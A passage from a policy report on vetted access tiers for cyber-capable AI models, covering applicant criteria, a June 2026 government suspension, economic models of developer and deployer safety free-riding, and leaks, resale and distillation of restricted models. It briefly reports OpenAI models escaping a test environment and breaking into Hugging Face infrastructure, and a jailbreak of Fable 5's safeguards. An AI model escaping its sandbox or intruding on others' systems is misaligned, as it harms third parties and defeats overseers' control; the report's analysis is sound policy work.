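| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Security customers that OpenAI vets for authorised testing | The same factors, with stronger verification | Research into flaws, exploit validation and security testing, with specialised models | For GPT-6 Cyber, requests from approved networks by default and extra monitoring. Possible limits on use without data retention |

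OpenAI's and Anthropic's tiers don't match exactly. OpenAI treats looking for new flaws as ordinary Daybreak Blue work, while Anthropic lets anyone use its general models to search their own source code for them and asks for verification only when the safeguards start to interfere.

Approval isn't permanent at either company. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An error by OpenAI caused some Daybreak users to lose access. OpenAI apologised and asked them to verify again, but warned that it would judge them by its current rules and might not restore their access.

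### Biology and Google

Because Fable's filters block professional questions about biology and drug development, Anthropic initially kept researchers in those fields on its Opus models while it worked with the US government on a way to give them access to Mythos. By November, life scientists could apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval in one field doesn't carry over to another, so the ordinary biology safeguards still apply to members of the Cyber Verification Program. This is reasonable because penetration testers don't need to design proteins for their work.

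Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar principle in a safety plan by Shah and colleagues, which would limit vetted users to particular uses. Reviewers would have to approve each user for a specific purpose. For instance, a hospital's security staff might get help with attacking a copy of the hospital's network but not with making a toxin, and the hospital's chemists might get help with neither. Someone who stole an approved account would gain only the capabilities its owner needed. However, the plan is a research agenda and doesn't specify which documents applicants would need or how long they would wait.

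### What the criteria select for

In these programmes, developers consider at least five things about an applicant: the importance of what it defends, its ability to use the model well, its honesty, its own security, and the country and government it answers to. These criteria often favour different organisations.

Glasswing chose participants mainly by how important their systems were. OpenAI also considered importance, offering GPT-5.5-Cyber first to defenders of critical infrastructure. The case for this criterion is strong when places are few, because one repair in widely used code can protect millions of people. It weakens as a programme grows, because admitting a small applicant no longer has to mean turning away a large one.

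Ability matters because a list of flaws is useless to an organisation that can't fix them. Anthropic's Red Team applicants prove their skill with certificates, published research or past reports. The skill that makes an applicant more useful as a defender also makes them more dangerous as an attacker, so developers should check the honesty of skilled applicants more closely.

Ability to pay also affects who gets access. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, about two-thirds less than Mythos Preview cost, but large searches are still expensive. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, cost $1.2 million and covered 948 potential issues, about $1,270 each. Few volunteer projects could afford that. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* therefore commits $1 billion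 to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. Anthropic created a $35 million fund of credits for work on open-source software.

An applicant's honesty is the hardest thing for a developer to observe. A developer can check a passport to learn who the applicant is, which gives it someone to hold responsible, but the check doesn't reveal what the applicant intends. Anthropic also considers who will ultimately benefit. In its October rules, it promised more caution towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capability on or put it to another use. Yet the US National Security Agency, an intelligence service, had decided to use Mythos Preview, according to Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?*. This is compatible with the October rules,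 which concern suppliers to such agencies and call for caution without banning anyone, but it suggests that the government involved makes a difference.

An applicant's own security matters because anyone who steals an approved account gets all its access. The conditions are sensible, but they favour organisations that are already well defended. A bank can easily run background checks and issue managed laptops. A small water company with one technician may not be able to do either, though it may need help more than the bank does. Defense Access has looser requirements, which should let many such organisations in, but even that tier becomes stricter in mid-December.

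Neither company publishes a simple list of permitted countries in its cyber entry rules. In October Anthropic said it considered an applicant's legal and regulatory environment, the risk of diversion (someone passing the capability to people Anthropic had not approved) and the risk that someone could force the applicant to give access. An honest company could fail that last test because of the laws where it operates. Anthropic was also working with the US government to make more organisations eligible in the United States and abroad.

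These criteria mostly concern what an applicant is. Only OpenAI's reference to strengthening the wider ecosystem comes close to covering what the applicant will do for others, and it doesn't specify an amount of work. A developer could instead give access only to applicants that contribute to shared repairs, as in the earlier example of ten companies that each paid 12. Without such a condition, a bank can pass every check, use the model only on its private code and leave other members to repair the shared software.

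### The June 2026 directive

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Later that month the US government issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls normally determine which goods and technology may go abroad, but this order affected Americans too. Anthropic apologised to customers for Mythos 5 being unavailable, and later announced that it had restored the model to "a set of US organizations" with the government's approval.

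The government's order suspended both Anthropic's restricted model and its filtered one, so neither vetting customers nor blocking functions protected the company's right to choose whom to serve.

It is less clear how far the government also chose the customers. It could have drawn up the list of organisations that got Mythos 5 back, or Anthropic could have proposed a list for it to approve or veto. Either way, being American helped, because the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were all in the United States, while the June expansion of Glasswing had covered more than 15 countries.

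Although the government has pushed for less access at other times, Built In says that it had pressed for wider use of Mythos, and that Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup reportedly received the model for testing at the urging of US officials. The government was also involved before the directive. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June, it credited several weeks of work with the government, among others. By October, the rules made government involvement routine through the joint review of Specialized Access.

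This could weaken the incentive that Klein and Murphy described, in which a dealer behaves well to keep a profitable relationship. If a deployer thinks a government may cut off its access next month however carefully it behaves, the future relationship is worth less to it, and it has less reason to behave well.

### What applicants can find out

Axios called the AI companies "kingmakers" because access to their models now affects which security firms can compete. A firm that is refused access will want to know why, and whether a rival got access on easier terms. Kembery and Reed argued in 2024 that developers should include a procedure for access decisions in their safety frameworks.

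OpenAI's stated policy addresses part of this complaint. In April, OpenAI said it wanted to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use and who doesn't". It promised clear, objective criteria, mainly identity checks, and more automation over time. It also said it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. But it still reviews requests and tells applicants that approval isn't automatic. It introduces its factors with "such as", so applicants can't know whether the list is complete. Deciding how risky an applicant is, or how much it could strengthen the wider ecosystem, also takes more judgement than checking its identity.

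Anthropic's rules are more detailed but leave the company similar discretion. An applicant for Red Team Access can supply every document on the list and still be refused, because Anthropic says that matching a description doesn't guarantee approval. In October it published five kinds of reason for refusing an organisation: the nature of its work, difficulty in verifying it, its legal environment and the risk of diversion, the customers it ultimately serves, and the tier it had applied for. The December version of the page omits these reasons. It says refused applicants may reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but that is hard to do without knowing what was wrong with the first application.

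Developers will make mistakes at this scale. In July Anthropic said it expected to turn down some eligible applicants and was trying to do so less often. Approved users have complaints too. Axios reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. In November, some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Wrongful refusals do the most harm when attackers already have a good substitute for the restricted model.

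Developers can reasonably keep some details private, such as the warning signs their reviewers look for. If a developer published exactly which combination of company age, website and references gets an applicant through, a criminal could assemble it. But developers could publish how many applications they refuse, the broad reason for each refusal and the countries applicants come from without helping criminals much. Outsiders could then at least check whether small and foreign defenders get through as often as large American ones.

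## Developers and deployers who rely on each other's safety work

When a developer relaxes its filters for an approved security firm, the firm has to do more of the screening. It decides which staff may use the model and which systems they may attack, and it has to notice if someone exceeds those limits. Each company may then count on the other to catch a mistake. Two economic models of this kind of reliance in the general AI market give different results on whether a weak safety rule can make products less safe.

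### One developer and one deployer

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) describe a game between a developer that makes a general-purpose model and a deployer that adapts it for a particular use. The paper has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the deployer or both. The two companies then agree on how to share the revenue. Next, the developer decides how much safety to build into its model, and the deployer sees the result and decides how much to add. Finally, the product goes on sale. If either company walks away, both get nothing.

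Their profits are

Developer's profit = δ × r × s<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>0</sub> × s<sub>0</sub><sup>2</sup>

Deployer's profit = (1 − δ) × r × s<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>1</sub> × (s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>0</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

Here s<sub>0</sub> is the safety of the developer's model and s<sub>1</sub> is the safety of the finished product. Each unit of safety in the product brings in revenue r, and the developer gets a share δ of it. The parameters c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> are how expensive safety work is for each company. Because costs are quadratic, each unit of safety costs more than the one before.

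Suppose each point of safety brings in £100, the two companies split the revenue equally, and a company that adds n points spends n<sup>2</sup> pounds. Each company then gets £50 for every point. The 25th point costs it £49 and the 26th would cost £51, so each stops at 25. The product reaches 50 points, and each company receives £2,500, spends £625 and makes a profit of £1,875.

The deployer adds 25 points however much the developer has done, because the deployer's cost depends only on how much it adds itself. A developer that did nothing would therefore get £1,250, half the revenue from a 25-point product, so it is better off doing its part.

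### How a weak standard can backfire

Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach 40 points and makes only the deployer responsible for meeting that requirement. The product already reaches 50, so the rule looks harmless.

But the developer can now stop work altogether, because the deployer would have to bring the product up to 40 points alone. The developer would get £2,000 and spend nothing, which is more than £1,875. The deployer would earn £2,000 and spend £1,600, leaving it with £400. It would get nothing by withdrawing, so it stays. The deployer adds 15 more points than before, the developer adds 25 fewer, and the product's safety falls from 50 to 40.

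The developer is now free-riding on the deployer's work, because the rule guarantees a 40-point product whatever the developer does.

In this example, any standard between 37.5 and 50 points lowers safety. Below 37.5, the developer would earn less by stopping than by carrying on, so nothing changes. A standard of 50 or more can't make the product less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some standard a little below the unregulated level will backfire whenever both companies get part of the revenue. The range is narrower when the developer's share is small. If the developer got a fifth of the revenue instead of half, only standards between 45 and 50 would backfire.

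The preprint's worked example uses the equivalent of a 49-point standard and lets the companies agree on the revenue split that maximises their combined profit. Safety falls only from 50 to 49 points, but the developer's share of the revenue rises from half to almost 88% and the deployer's profit disappears. The deployer therefore loses far more than the product's users do.

A fuller version of the model also lets both companies work on performance. The researchers solved 49,686 versions with different standards and revenue shares, and again found that the standard backfired when it was slightly below the unregulated level and fell mostly on the deployer. In a separate illustration with three deployers, a standard on deployers alone made two of the products less safe. The companies may also specialise when it is expensive for one company to improve both safety and performance. If only the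 deployer has a safety duty, the developer then works on performance and leaves safety to the deployer.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but imposes no requirements on large suppliers, who may then relax their own quality controls. He also says the model shows that backfiring is possible but does not measure the effect of any existing law. Only data on real companies could show how often backfiring happens.

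### Standards that raise safety

In the same example, the results change when the standard is stricter or when the developer must also meet one. The last row below is Laufer and colleagues' own combination, and the others follow from their formulas with an equal revenue split.

| Minimum standard | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Product's safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
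| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | £1,875 | £1,875 |
| 40 for the product, on the deployer alone | 0 | 40 | 40 | £2,000 | £400 |
| 72 for the product, on the deployer alone | 12 | 60 | 72 | £3,456 | £0 |
| 50 for the model, on the developer alone | 50 | 25 | 75 | £1,250 | £3,125 |
| 50 for the model and 100 for the product, on both | 50 | 50 | 100 | £2,500 | £2,500 |

The strict standard on the deployer works because the developer has to add at least 12 points itself. If it added fewer, the deployer would lose money and withdraw. A standard on the developer alone also raises safety, but the developer pays for it while the deployer gets much of the gain. With standards on both, safety doubles and each company earns a third more than without regulation.

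A regulator can make both companies richer because they can't rely on each other's promises. Suppose each promises to add 50 points, and the developer goes first and keeps its promise. The deployer can then earn £2,500 by also adding 50 points or £3,125 by adding only 25. If it adds only 25, the developer is left with £1,250, less than it would have made with no agreement. The developer can foresee this, so it never adds the 50 points. A standard on both companies would prevent the deployer from adding less. A contract could do the same if each company could enforce the other's side of it.

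### Several deployers in competition

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion about weak standards. Its model has one developer and at least two deployers. The developer does its safety work first. Each deployer then negotiates its own fee, adds further safety work and competes for customers.

Safety work here means collecting examples and training the model on them. Tsoy imagines travel agencies that use a chatbot which might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency suffers the damage to its reputation, and the developer benefits from safety only because a safer model commands a higher fee. A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

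a + b/(k + n<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>β</sup>

where k is the number of examples the deployer collects and n is the number the developer collects. The cost of accidents is larger when b is larger, and it falls faster with training when β is larger. The remaining costs are in a. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 and discounts the developer's examples because they are less relevant to the deployer's work. If ρ is 0.5, for instance, 10,000 of the developer's examples are worth 100 of the deployer's.

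Each additional example costs the deployer the same to collect but prevents fewer accidents than the one before. The deployer therefore aims for a fixed total and supplies whatever the developer doesn't. If that total is equivalent to 100 of the deployer's own examples, the deployer adds 60 when the developer supplies the equivalent of 40, and 80 when the developer supplies the equivalent of only 20.

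A rule requiring a total of 90 changes nothing, because deployers already reach 100. A rule requiring 120 raises safety without reducing the developer's work, though it reduces profits and could lead some deployers to give up on AI. A rule for the developer alone may not raise safety. If the regulator makes the developer supply 40 instead of 20, each deployer adds 60 instead of 80. This can still save money, because one piece of work by the developer replaces work by every deployer.

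The developer may still do too little. For example, safety work might cost it £6 million and save each of ten deployers £1 million, for a net industry gain of £4 million. But the developer has to spend the money before it negotiates fees. If it has equal bargaining power with each deployer and charges a flat subscription, it recovers half of the savings, or £5 million. It would lose £1 million, so it doesn't do the work. The deployers would gain by paying for it jointly, but each negotiates alone.

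This problem shrinks as the number of deployers grows, because the developer collects money from each one. With enough deployers, the developer may do so much safety work that they add none. Tsoy finds that a developer invests more in safety when it charges subscriptions than when it charges by the token, as Anthropic does for its Mythos models. A per-token charge raises the deployer's cost on each sale, so the deployer loses more from reduced sales than the developer gains.

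Competition pushes deployers the other way, towards more safety work than would maximise the industry's profit. A safer product lowers a deployer's costs and helps it win customers, but the customers it takes from rivals are not a gain for the industry as a whole. With five deployers, products halfway between unrelated and identical, and β equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas put the deployers' target about 53% above the level that would maximise the industry's profit.

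That doesn't make the target too high for society, because in the same case the level that is best for companies and customers together is about 4% higher, even without counting direct harm to customers from accidents. Competition also reduces the profits that pay for safety work, so adding more rivals lowers each deployer's target.

Policies to encourage competition can therefore have mixed effects. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a developer with two rival deployers and finds that encouraging competition on quality always benefits consumers. Encouraging price competition benefits them only when computing or preparing data is expensive, partly because lower prices give deployers less reason to improve their products. Quality in the model means general usefulness, so the result applies to safety only if customers can recognise a safer product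 and value it.

### Why the models disagree

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the simple cost function in Laufer and colleagues' model and its lack of direct competition and bargaining. The formulas suggest that the costs and benefits of safety work matter most. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the deployer adds 25 points whatever the developer does, so if the developer cuts its work, the product gets worse and both companies lose revenue. A standard on the deployer changes this by forcing the deployer to make up for those cuts. In Tsoy's model the deployer makes up for them anyway, so a weak standard gives the developer no new opportunity to cut its work.

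Competition and the timing of negotiations seem to matter less to this disagreement. Regardless of when it negotiated the fee, a single deployer would also aim for a fixed total if each additional example cost the same but added less benefit than the last. Backfiring still occurs in Laufer and colleagues' illustration with three deployers.

Free-riding can therefore still occur under Tsoy's result, because the developer can leave safety work to its deployers even without a regulator. The two models mainly disagree about whether a weak standard would make this worse.

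### What carries over to restricted tiers

The standard that backfires in Laufer and colleagues' model sets a level for the finished product, so the deployer has to make up whatever the developer leaves out. Anthropic's conditions for Red Team Access instead list specific measures, such as background checks and controls on outgoing traffic, and the list doesn't get longer when the developer does less. If the deployer in the earlier example had to add at least 30 points of its own, the developer would still add 25, and the product would reach 55. But a deployer following a fixed list won't make up for a filter that turns out to be weak.

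A developer that writes the list has reason to ask for a lot, because it shares the revenue from the deployer's work without bearing the cost. In the example, it could demand up to 68 points before the deployer gave up the deal. But that would leave the deployer with almost no profit to lose and, on Klein and Murphy's theory, little reason to comply when nobody is checking.

Entry conditions also bind only the deployer. The developer can refuse to serve a deployer that neglects its duties, but the deployer has no similar power over how much the developer spends on its filters. A restricted programme can therefore enforce the deployer's side of the bargain that made both companies better off, but whether the developer keeps its side still depends on law, reputation or self-interest.

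Relaxing a filter for vetted deployers isn't free-riding in itself, because it saves the developer little money and is meant to let the deployer do work the filter would block. The developer would be free-riding if it also cut back on other precautions, such as testing the remaining filters, because it expected deployers to catch any misuse.

A deployer's trust in the developer's filter raises a different problem, because a good filter makes the deployer's own checks look less useful. If people inside a deployer make 1,000 harmful requests, and the checks and the filter each stop 90% of the requests that reach them, 10 get through. Dropping the checks would let through 90 more, but without the filter it would let through 900 more. The checks therefore become much more important when the developer relaxes the filter for a trusted customer, and the deployer has to realise this and act on it.

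Both models assume that the deployer knows exactly how much safety the developer has provided. In practice, the deployer may guess wrong. A deployer with a target of 100 that believes the developer has supplied 60 will add 40. If the developer has actually supplied 40, the total is 80. Nobody intended this shortfall, and the deployer has been careless only if it could have found out the true figure.

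Both models also assume that companies have a financial reason to care about safety. In Laufer and colleagues' model, customers pay more for a safer product, and in Tsoy's, accidents cost the deployer money. But the victim of a cyberattack may have no connection with either company, and a professional tester may even prefer an AI model that refuses less. If safety brought in no revenue, neither company in Laufer and colleagues' model would do any voluntary safety work. A weak standard would then have no voluntary work to undermine, but the harm to strangers would go unaddressed.

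Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and focuses on smaller errors that training reduces predictably. The model assumes that accidents grow in proportion to use, which is reasonable for a travel chatbot but a poor fit for an attacker who keeps searching for the one request a filter misses. One stolen account could do more damage than a million ordinary conversations. Regulators writing rules for dangerous capabilities therefore shouldn't rely on the finding that weak standards are harmless.

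Neither model includes vetting. Any deployer that finds the product worthwhile can have it, and every deployer tries to make the product safe as long as doing so benefits it. The models can't be used to study an applicant that wants the capability in order to misuse it, or a developer that rejects careless companies. They are more useful for judging how two honest companies divide safety work after the developer has approved the deployer.

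### Legal duties for deployers that modify a model

Lawmakers could address the division of work by giving deployers their own duties. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers this for companies that modify someone else's model, either by fine-tuning it (retraining it on their own data) or by building software around it that lets it do more. The proposal leaves out firms that use a model unmodified. A security company that builds a restricted model into its own automated testing system could be covered, while a bank that runs the unmodified model on its own code would not.

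The case for placing legal duties on deployers who modify a model is that their changes can defeat the developer's precautions. A deployer might remove a refusal that the developer trained into the model, or improve the model's skills for a good purpose and make it more dangerous as a side effect. The developer can't foresee every change. If the law applies only to developers, a regulator may also have no way to act against a deployer when the developer's precautions fail.

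There are many deployers, ranging from individuals to large corporations, and a rule that suits a large corporation could overwhelm a small firm. Deployers may also know too little about the underlying model to find its risks. Developers are usually better funded and fewer in number, which makes them easier to regulate.

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches. Under direct regulation, selected deployers might have to test a modified model for new dangerous capabilities or report incidents. The law could instead require developers to limit risky modifications, though this might lead them to restrict too much and wouldn't catch everything. Or governments could rely on voluntary guidance and explain how existing law on compensation for harm applies. Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for developers and deployers, legal duties for developers, and targeted duties for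 deployers who could still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

Restricted access weakens one objection to direct regulation. The developer already has a list of approved organisations whose identities it has checked, so a regulator wouldn't have to search the whole economy for deployers. The regulator could limit its rules to deployers that get relaxed safeguards and also modify the model or serve outside customers. The lack of information is harder to solve, because a developer that protects its model's weights also prevents deployers from examining them.

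Developers sometimes lack information that deployers have. Fast Company Middle East reports that the US government's order in June required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and that the company withdrew the models for all users because it couldn't verify nationality in real time. An employer usually knows much more about its staff than the developer does. If the law placed such a duty on the developer alone, deployers might still have to do most of the checking.

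In Tsoy's model, moving part of an existing liability from deployers to the developer would not change the amount of safety work, because the developer would recover the money through higher fees. Additional liability would encourage safety work by making accidents more expensive, but it would also reduce the profits that pay for that work. The first effect is stronger when safety work can prevent most of the accidents. These results assume that somebody can pay for the harm, which may not be true after a catastrophe.

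The European Union's AI Act already places duties on both developers and deployers. As Williams and colleagues explain, it requires developers of general-purpose models to give certain users information and documentation about the models. This documentation should help deployers avoid overestimating the developer's safeguards. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it and protect it against cyberattack. Companies that build applications have separate safety and transparency duties.

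A company that modifies a model might also take on some of a model developer's duties, because the Act recognises that modifying or fine-tuning a model can create a new one. Williams and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the circumstances in which this happens needed clarifying, and that the EU's AI Office, which oversees these models, expected very few such companies to qualify. Duties at both levels resemble the arrangement that works best in Laufer and colleagues' model, but that result depends on both standards being high enough.

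A regulator could use incident reports to learn which company's precautions had failed. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office, and it was well placed to do so because the incident began in its own test. But if an approved customer's employee misused a model, the customer might notice first, and it would have a reason to keep quiet if it could lose access by reporting the problem.

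## Careless deployers and access passed to others

Deployers in the same access tier depend on each other as well as on the developer. Each pays for its own security and for checks on its own users, but a leak at one could lead the developer or a government to suspend the model for everyone. In the suspension of June 2026, customers lost access through no fault of their own.

### Ten deployers and one suspension

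In an invented example, ten deployers use the same restricted model. Checks on end users cost each deployer $200,000 a year, and a suspension would cost each one $5 million. If nobody checks, the chance of a suspension is 25% a year. Each deployer that starts checking cuts that chance by 2 percentage points.

One deployer's checks cost $200,000 a year but save it an average of only $100,000, which is 2% of $5 million, so the deployer doesn't buy them. The same checks save the ten deployers a combined $1 million a year. If all ten bought checks, the chance of a suspension would fall to 5%, and each deployer would save an average of $1 million a year for its $200,000.

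The deployers would find it hard to keep an agreement to check. If nine are checking, the tenth can stop, save $200,000 and accept an extra risk worth $100,000. It comes out $100,000 ahead, while the other nine lose $900,000 between them. The tenth is free-riding because it still benefits from the lower risk that the others pay for. These figures exclude any harm a misused model might do to strangers.

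The gap widens as a programme grows. With twenty deployers, one deployer's checks would be worth $2 million to the group but still only $100,000 to the deployer that pays for them. By Olson's rule, a deployer will still pay if it has enough at stake, which here means that a suspension would cost it more than $10 million. A security firm that has built its main product on the model might lose that much.

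### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, an economic analysis of computer security, Varian distinguishes three ways people's efforts can combine, using a city's defences as an example. The city's safety depends on total effort if the wall's strength comes from all the builders' work added together, on the weakest link if attackers can get over the wall at its lowest point, and on the best shot if there are several walls and only the highest one matters.

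Each member of the group expects to gain

v × P − c × x

where x is the member's own effort, c is the cost of each unit of effort, v is what a working system is worth to that member, and P is the probability that the system works. P rises with the group's combined effort, though by less with each extra unit. The combined effort is the sum of the members' efforts in the first case, the smallest of them in the second and the largest in the third.

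When security depends on total effort, each member wants a certain amount of work done and doesn't care who does it. Suppose company A wants 60 hours of security work a week, and company B, which has more to lose, wants 100. B does all 100 hours and A does none, because A already gets more than it wants. The total is still too low for the two companies together, because B ignores the benefit to A when deciding how much to do. The work may also cost more than necessary, since A might be able to do it more cheaply.

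The outcome can be worse if the companies decide in turn. If B goes first and commits to doing nothing, A will supply the 60 hours it wants for itself. B may prefer getting those 60 hours free to paying for 100.

The ten-deployer example is a case of total effort, because the reductions in risk add up. It differs from Varian's model in a way that matters for access tiers, because each deployer can check only its own users. Even a very keen deployer therefore can't do the others' checking for them.

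Varian's remedy in the total-effort case is to fine the member that can prevent a failure most cheaply, by an amount equal to everyone else's losses. In the example, a contract could make the deployer at fault pay the other nine's losses of $45 million. Its checks would then save it 2% of $50 million, or $1 million a year, so it would buy them. This works only if the deployer could pay. A small firm that would go bankrupt before paying the last $40 million has little reason to worry about that part of the loss. Varian also warns that if the other members receive too much compensation, some of them may want the system to fail.

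### When one weak member sets the level

In the weakest-link case, no member gains by being more careful than the least careful one, so each matches the lowest level of care it expects from the others. Identical members don't free-ride, because the others' work can't make up for what one of them leaves undone. They can still all take little care if each expects little from the rest.

Unequal costs can also keep members from adopting a safeguard that would benefit the group as a whole. Suppose a stronger login system would be worth $100,000 to each of ten deployers, but only if all ten install it. It would cost nine of them $50,000 each and the tenth, a small firm with old computers, $200,000. The tenth refuses, so the others have no reason to install it either, although installing it everywhere would cost $650,000 in total and bring $1 million in benefits. If each of the nine gave the small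 firm $12,000, all ten would come out ahead.

Varian finds that when members' costs differ, weakest-link systems become less reliable as they gain members, because a newcomer may find security more expensive than anyone already there. Total-effort systems become more reliable, because a newcomer may find it cheaper. For weakest-link systems he recommends a standard of due care, under which a member pays for the damage from a failure only if it fell short of the standard. Members then also know what to expect from each other. A developer's entry conditions, such as phishing-resistant logins, can set shared expectations in the same way, even if nobody has to pay damages.

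Stolen credentials fit the weakest-link case best, because a thief needs only one approved account and has reason to pick the deployer with the poorest security. They fit less well if thieves choose targets at random, because every deployer's precautions then reduce thefts.

The amount of misuse by end users depends mostly on deployers' total effort to prevent it. Each deployer screens its own customers, and each criminal it turns away is one fewer with access. But if a criminal can apply to one deployer after another until one accepts him, the least careful deployer matters most.

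Looking for a particular flaw in shared software is a best-shot problem. Once one company finds the flaw and the maintainers fix it, a second company gains nothing by finding it again. The company with the most to gain relative to its costs does the search, and little is lost if the others do less, though that company may still search less than the group would like. But a large program has many flaws, and different searchers may find different ones, in which case their work adds up, as it does with total effort.

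### Leaks of restricted models

The clearest public case of a leak from a restricted tier came through one of the developer's suppliers. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (Arab News, 2026) says they had used it regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. SiliconANGLE (2026) says that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, and Fortune (2026) says the group reportedly still had access when the story came out. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor or affected its own systems.

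This fits the weakest-link case, but the weak link was outside the group of approved deployers. Even if every company in Project Glasswing had had perfect security, people on the forum would still have reached the model. Anthropic continued the programme after the leak and expanded it in June. The leak is better evidence that developers need to watch their suppliers than that deployers free-ride on each other.

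A second possible leak is much less certain. Semafor reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the White House imposed its June restrictions partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Semafor could not establish which group it was or how it might have gained access, and neither Anthropic nor the White House immediately responded to its questions.

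David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a different reason. He said that the government had learned of a jailbreak in Fable 5 (a way around the model's safeguards) and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Amazon alerted White House officials to the jailbreak on 12 June.

If the jailbreak caused the suspension, no deployer could have prevented it by checking its own users. After seeing what followed Amazon's warning, another Glasswing partner that finds a fault might conclude that reporting it to the government could end everyone's access, including its own.

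Neither case shows a vetted deployer neglecting its checks. There is far more evidence of misuse by ordinary customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a large extortion operation that used Claude, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware made with AI. In a later study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These bans predate Project Glasswing, so the figure doesn't measure how often approved users of Mythos misuse the model.

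### Shared accounts and resale

A deployer may also pass on access deliberately. Suppose one of the ten deployers in the invented example could earn $300,000 a year by selling access to companies that the developer hasn't approved, and that this raises the yearly chance of a suspension by 3 percentage points. The extra risk costs the seller an expected $150,000 a year, leaving it a profit of $150,000, and costs the other nine a total of $1.35 million. This is moral hazard, because the seller keeps all the revenue but bears only a tenth of the deployers' expected loss.

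A tester may also lend a login to a colleague just to save time. The developer then can't tell which of them made a request, and the colleague may keep the password after leaving the firm.

Documented resale involves ordinary accounts. Tom's Hardware reported on a grey market in China that sold access to Claude at up to 90% off, sometimes by dividing one subscription among dozens of users. Researchers at CISPA, a German security research centre, audited 17 such services and found that many supplied a different model from the one they advertised. Fewer people therefore get the real model than buy resold access to it.

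Some resale operations are large. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of using 5,380 fraudulent accounts to send Anthropic almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers in ten days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

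Anthropic said in its February account that it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because people exploited these routes most often to set up fraudulent accounts. So programmes meant for security researchers had attracted impostors before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic doesn't say how many impostors there were or whether any got relaxed safeguards.

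### Copying a model through its outputs

A customer can also pass on a capability by distillation, without sharing an account. Developers allow some distillation and use it themselves to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models, but their terms forbid customers from using it to build a rival model.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

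In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to US senators and White House officials. It blamed operators linked to Alibaba for 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*. Alibaba had no comment. The campaign lasted from 22 April to 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

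OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar effort, which began in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. This reasoning is the working a model does before it answers. Tom's Hardware reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users and notes that the attempts did not necessarily succeed. By November, OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*.

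These claims come mostly from companies that compete with the accused. OpenAI linked part of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) says OpenAI gave no hard evidence. US government agencies have since made a broader accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies and says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot had denied in July creating Kimi K3 by distillation.

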